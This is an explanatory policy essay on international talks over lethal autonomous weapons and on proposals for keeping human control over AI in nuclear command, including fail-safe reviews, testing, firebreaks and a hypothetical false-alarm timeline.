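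The definition adopted in September 2026 could reach beyond the jet. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", while the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". The law professor Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser phrase might include any sensor or computer in a network that can contribute to an attack. In Australia's missile test, a crewed F/A-18F found the target for an uncrewed MQ-28. If the MQ-28 had fired autonomously, the F/A-18F's radar might have counted as part of the autonomous weapon and needed its own legal review. The group's chair said the two phrases meant the same thing.

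Under the draft, a supervised jet would be lawful if its commander respected the limits. The draft does not define deactivation "in a timely manner", so a supervisor with only a second to stop a shot might meet the requirement. It gives self-defence no special treatment, whereas the Pentagon's directive exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. The draft allows some types of system to be excluded later.

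The draft would not automatically ban a jet that fires after losing its link. It requires timely deactivation "and/or" a self-disabling mechanism, so a timer that locked the missiles after 20 minutes might be enough. The group had discussed the underlying question in 2025, when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people must control the moment of attack or whether in some situations they can exercise control beforehand by setting limits.

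Limits set beforehand quickly lose their value in the air. Suppose a pilot checks a patrol zone 200 kilometres across and finds no civilian aircraft. An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour could get from the edge to the centre in under seven minutes. The jet might comply with the draft in airspace closed to civilian traffic, but under a busy air route its effects would be so hard to anticipate that using it would probably be illegal.

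The laws of war also require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. According to *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy West Point, an operator who selects a target in advance can complete that duty before sending the weapon. Sari (2026) argues that people cannot complete it when they switch on an autonomous weapon, because part of the work falls to the machine. A jet without a link would have to identify each aircraft itself. The legality of the third jet largely depends on whether the law allows a machine to do this. The December draft gives no clear answer, because it calls for a human to assess the legal obligations but doesn't say that this must happen for each target.

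### Why governments disagree

The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and it prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty. In earlier sessions, American diplomats also argued that autonomous functions can carry out a commander's intentions more accurately. This is plausible for a jet that could fly close to an unknown aircraft to identify it. But the argument supports allowing well-tested weapons, which the draft would allow.

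Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It objects to "meaningful human control" and to much of the draft's other wording. In its 2024 comment to the UN, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, Russia also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". These terms are vague, as the three jets show. Negotiators could define them, but in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

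China has supported the idea of a binding agreement while defining its subject very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and can develop in ways people did not expect.

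If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, hardly any real system would qualify. The supervised jet would be acceptable because a person can stop it. The jet that has lost its link might have the first three features, but it would not be banned if it could distinguish fighters from airliners or did not learn in flight. No commander wants a weapon that attacks at random and that nobody can stop, so China would give up very little under such a ban.

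India has called a binding treaty premature and wants the work to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto like every other member. It voted against the 2023 resolution partly to avoid a parallel process. It was not among the five states that opposed the 2026 resolution, which sent the negotiations to the CCW.

Britain has long argued that existing law is adequate if states apply it properly. In 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles that set out bans and other measures based on that law. France has been closer to the states that want a treaty. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, those that operate outside any human command, and has worked with Germany and others on the two-part approach. But France wants to keep weapons with some autonomous functions, and it is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany its own fighters.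 A ban that covered only weapons outside human command would not affect those aircraft.

The seven states that wanted to finish in 2027 led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, they are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argue that the existing laws were written on the assumption that a person would make the judgements they require, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Pakistan, the only nuclear-armed state to have campaigned for a ban from the start, told the November conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided.

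These states could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one. The treaty could still influence them if their allies joined and refused to host or buy prohibited weapons. But allies can also leave, as Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. An autonomy ban would also be harder to check than a mine ban, because inspectors can count mines, but a software update could turn a permitted jet into a prohibited one.

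### The military AI summits and the American declaration

Some governments have sought agreement through voluntary texts that cover all military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first was held in The Hague in February 2023, and Russia was not invited. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its general call for responsible use of military AI.

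The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at that summit. Signatories promise legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, realistic testing, training against automation bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not promise that a person will approve each attack, so all three jets could comply. The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version of November 2023 left this out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. It did more to coordinate American partners than to restrain rivals, because China, Russia and India had not endorsed it.

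The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which includes the nuclear wording. About 60 states, again including the United States, endorsed it, but China declined.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear accepting them while their rivals do not. Delegates also told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The document was voluntary, so the American refusal changed no legal obligation. But the United States had declined to sign the kind of guidelines it said it preferred to a treaty, and seven months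 later it was also seeking deletions from the CCW draft.

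## Proposals to make human control of nuclear weapons effective

Most nuclear-armed governments have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons without explaining how a warning crew or a president would exercise it. Research groups and arms control organisations have proposed ways to put the principle into practice. A government could carry out some of these proposals alone, while others need agreement between rivals. Hardly any include a budget, although money may matter less than the secrecy, speed or military options that a government would have to give up.

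### Reviewing the whole system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

Such a review could find faults that nobody notices because each office checks only its own equipment. Reviewers would need to list the AI programs whose output can reach nuclear decision-makers, trace that output from office to office, and look for places where two apparently separate checks use the same software. AI is already entering intelligence analysis and targeting, so a review confined to official nuclear systems would miss much of it, as it would have missed the chatbot that misdescribed a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

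The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that AI behaves largely as its designers intended or that engineers can test it adequately. Earlier reviewers could assume both about the equipment they reviewed. AI models also change quickly, so a review every ten years would soon be out of date unless major software changes also triggered reviews.

The reviewers would need access to some of a country's most secret systems while staying independent of the people who run them. Su and colleagues, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cite a 2022 American review as a model and say that future reviews should cover technical failures of AI. They also suggest that friendly nuclear powers develop common ways to assess these risks. Their precedent is permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

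### Testing each program with its operators

A review of the whole system would still need evidence about each program in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests. Officials would measure how often a model produces made-up information when given data like those it would handle in service. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users.

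Strategic Command, DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the framework. Strategic Command would then apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The arrangement puts people who know nuclear operations in charge, but Strategic Command would help write and run the test, and would also use the product being tested. Independent fail-safe reviewers could check its work.

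*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, adds that officials should test for false alarms and judge the people and software together, not the model alone. Testers could do this by adding false alerts to exercises and counting how often crews catch them. If a crew caught 300 in a row, testers could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 in 100 alerts of that kind. Crews might still do worse in a real crisis, which no exercise can fully imitate.

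The federation estimates that modernising American nuclear forces will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. A thousandth of that would provide about $57 million a year for testing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The delay caused by testing is a more serious problem, since the Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly. Skilled testers are also scarce. People at the roundtable said that AI developers often know little about nuclear operations, while policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules.

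### A limit on the chance of an accident

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments should judge a command system by how likely it is to cause an accidental launch, whether or not a human is in the loop. They borrow their method from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Both work on nuclear policy at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

American nuclear regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. From 1975 engineers calculated how chains of failures could lead to an accident, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The commission illustrates this kind of rule with a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever mechanism the maker chooses.

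For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that an AI program invents threat data once in ten years. Backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, the crew then passes it on 1 time in 100, and the president launches 1 time in 100. These numbers are illustrative. The yearly chance of an accidental launch from this fault is:

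0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

That is 1 in 10 million, so this one fault would use up the whole allowance. If the crew checked the alert on a screen that got its information from the same program, they might pass on half of the errors instead of 1 in 100, and the risk would rise to 1 in 200,000. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the loop, but Saltini and Pan's method shows the difference in risk.

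The weakness is that nobody knows how often a president would act on a false warning, and experience can't confirm the total risk. It would take 30 million years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the limit had been met. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear strike show only that the rate is probably below 4 percent a year. The longer record of nuclear power stations is a reason for caution. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years, though neither plant was under American regulation.

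Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations handle human and organisational failings poorly, so they would also keep several layers of safeguards. They add that if governments tried and failed to calculate the risk, the attempt would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Shanahan says no simulation can reproduce the whole command network in a crisis, which is a reason to expect that failure.

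The method is more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one as safe. An analyst who misjudges the president's behaviour can still be right that a shared program makes an accident more likely. Someone independent would have to check the analyst's guesses, because an office that wanted a new program could choose estimates that would get it approved. American nuclear command has no equivalent of the regulator that oversees power stations.

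### Keeping AI out of some functions

The Arms Control Association prefers firm prohibitions. Its director, Daryl Kimball, proposed in July 2026 that nuclear-armed states build "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that lacked human approval. Under his proposal, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems, and AI would not select targets for nuclear war plans or propose new ones during a war.

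The association is developing these ideas with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the partners aim to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises based on American procedures, and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the policies would work in those countries. The exercises could show whether a rule that sounds sensible would be a hindrance in a crisis.

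Physical separation is easier to verify than a software setting because an inspector can see that no cable connects the warning and launch systems, and nobody can undo it with an update. It protects against a program that launches weapons by itself or sends false orders, but not against a president who orders a launch after believing a false warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand over the launch decision, and that miscalculation, arms races and the speed of machines are greater dangers.

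Banning AI from target selection would restrict more of the process, but it would also have a more serious drawback. In a war, planners might use AI to prepare a smaller strike in time, and without it a president might have only larger ones to choose from. Language models could still be used for the escalation studies that Peters wants, provided officials kept those studies separate from target lists. To keep support tools from drifting into targeting, the roundtable would require a new review, new tests and fresh approval before anyone moves one into a more sensitive role.

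Governments would give up less by banning automatic launch, since most don't want automatic launch anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using AI in automated retaliation. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. A ban would be most valuable if it stayed in force after AI improved. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing humans in the decision was "currently impractical", but better software could change that.

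Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, meaning uncrewed vehicles, such as drones and torpedoes, that carry nuclear weapons. They note that the ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that its vehicle was conventional. Air forces would then lose some uncrewed aircraft they wanted for conventional war.

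### Giving the warning crew something to check

Crews need evidence that does not come from the program they are checking. The simplest source is an independent channel without AI. For example, the older fixed-rule software could keep processing satellite data on separate computers, while radar data went to the crew without passing through the new model. This guards against false agreement between two sensors, which can occur when the same model processes data from both. Crews could also switch off a faulty model without losing their warning system. The military would have to maintain two sets of software and set a rule for when they disagree.

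A better warning display would show three things separately: how likely it is that the object is a rocket, whether the reading is unlike anything in the training data, and which other sensors have reported. A classifier that shows "97 percent confidence" is usually scoring how closely a reading resembles its training examples. An officer may take this for a 97 percent chance of attack, although attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate sensor would be false. Engineers can check the rocket estimate against the hundreds of space launches and missile tests each year, but they have no attacks against which to check an estimate of the chance of war.

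Exercises with false alarms would give crews practice in overruling the software, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. The proportion of false alarms is hard to choose because crews who almost never see one may come to trust every alert, while crews who see too many may dismiss a real attack. The exercises also need computers separate from the live warning system. In November 1979 a simulated attack got into the live American system and caused the alarm that had missile crews strapped into their chairs.

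### More time and better communication

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up launch on warning could extend the time to decide from minutes to hours or days, which would help with any false alarm, whether or not AI caused it. The change needs no new technology, but it would be riskiest for a country that doubts its forces would survive a first strike.

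AI could give leaders more time to decide, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) by CNA, an American research organisation, but they lose that time if they decide sooner. People at the federation's roundtable saw value in the slowness of diplomacy. Formally ruling out an early launch protects a president against pressure to hurry better than receiving the analysis sooner does.

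Rivals could also talk to each other during an alarm. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues suggest similar links for AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. A call is most useful to a government whose machine has caused an incident, such as an uncrewed submarine straying towards another country's nuclear base. It is less useful for judging a missile warning, because the other government would deny having launched whether or not it had.

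A message must also reach the radar crews. In January 1995, Russian crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the crews did not get the notice. Officials would need to confirm who was calling, because voices can be faked. A hotline costs little, but both governments have to staff it and answer it in a crisis.

### One alarm, from satellite to president

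A hypothetical false alarm in the American nuclear command chain shows where these measures would act. It is set in a tense week after a clash at sea, and nobody has launched a missile. An infrared satellite detects a gas-field fire through gaps in moving cloud and records it as a series of flashes. A machine-learning classifier, trained mostly on simulated attacks, labels eight of the flashes as missile launches. Earlier that day, another AI program mistook a column of lorries for mobile launchers leaving their base.

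| Minute | What happens without new safeguards | Measure that could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The classifier reports eight launches | Tests with unusual fires; a second, fixed-rule program | Nobody thought to test this kind of fire; the fire fools both programs |
| 2 | The crew sees "97 percent confidence" and reports an attack | A warning that the reading is unfamiliar; practice with false alarms | The crisis makes an attack seem likely |
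| 5 | A language model tells advisers that launchers have left their base | A ban on AI summaries at this stage; a label on claims that come from AI | Staff repeat the claim in their own words |
| 7 | The president joins the conference | A hotline call | The president does not believe the denial |
| 10 | Radars should start to detect missiles but do not; software keeps the alert active | A radar report that bypasses the AI | Jamming or a cyberattack could explain the empty screens |
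| 15 | The president has to decide whether to launch | A policy of not launching on warning | The president abandons the policy |

The table omits the gap between warning AI and launch systems because no software initiates a missile launch. People are in the loop from the second minute onwards, and each has some reason to believe the alarm. A fail-safe review would have had to find, months earlier, that both the warning and the supporting intelligence depended on image classifiers with similar weaknesses.

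Eight missiles on a long flight should be visible to radar by the tenth minute. If working radars show nothing by then, that is good evidence that the alarm is false, but it is only useful if the president hears about it. A separate radar report to the president would therefore help more than a better hotline.

The same measures also have to work if the missiles are real. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the fixed-rule program would probably also report them, the radars would confirm them from about the tenth minute, and the president could still order a launch. The safeguards would add little delay. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive after 15 minutes, which leaves hardly any time for checks, so only a policy of waiting protects against a mistake.

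### Why rivals cannot easily check software

Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count warheads on missiles. Software is much harder to inspect. A state could show one version and install another the next day. Even with the right version, inspectors could not reliably predict from a learned model's internal numbers how it would behave in an attack. They would also need to know which other systems it was connected to and what officers did with its output. No government would willingly allow such an inspection, because a rival who understood its warning software could learn how to fool it. Physical separation is easy to check by confirming that there is no connecting cable, but foreign inspectors can't enter the command post to look.

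Lin (2025) includes this difficulty among five principles for AI in nuclear forces. Another is that states should manage the risks by limiting themselves. They have reason to do so whatever their rivals do, because a false alarm that led to a launch would be a disaster for the country that made the mistake. Even if China neglected its own checks, an independent radar channel would still protect the United States from an American error. National reviews, tests and training can all protect a country in the same way.

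States have less self-interest in accepting other limits. A country that stopped using AI to track submarines would lose an advantage if its rival secretly continued. A state that gave up launch on warning might feel exposed if it thought the other side was preparing a first strike. Governments will want more than a promise before they accept such limits.

States can check some behaviour without seeing any software. Su and colleagues point to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one in 1972 on incidents at sea and one in 1989 on dangerous military activities. Both governed what forces did near each other, which each side could observe. A similar agreement might keep uncrewed vessels away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Navies could not always monitor compliance underwater without revealing where their submarines were, but ships and aircraft would be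 easier to watch.

Shared definitions would also help. American officials and specialists have counted rule-based programs as AI when describing their own warning systems, while another government might count only learned models. Two states could then make the same promise but keep different parts of the process under human control. If they agreed on which tasks the promise covered, they could describe their practices in comparable terms. The Arms Control Association wants states to report regularly to a standing group of experts, and Arms Control Today also proposes independent audits. A government could lie in such a report, but it would have to keep the lie consistent year after year with its budgets, its exercises and what foreign intelligence services discovered. A false report could also do harm by making a rival feel safer than it should.

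SIPRI's researchers think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic, given how little the nuclear powers trust each other. They propose starting in existing forums, such as the REAIM summits on military AI, and working towards national declarations that the UN Security Council might endorse. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is more hopeful. It suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements, because worry about AI has already produced modest cooperation. Trying to agree on definitions would be a low-risk way to test this, since neither side would have to reveal software or give up weapons.
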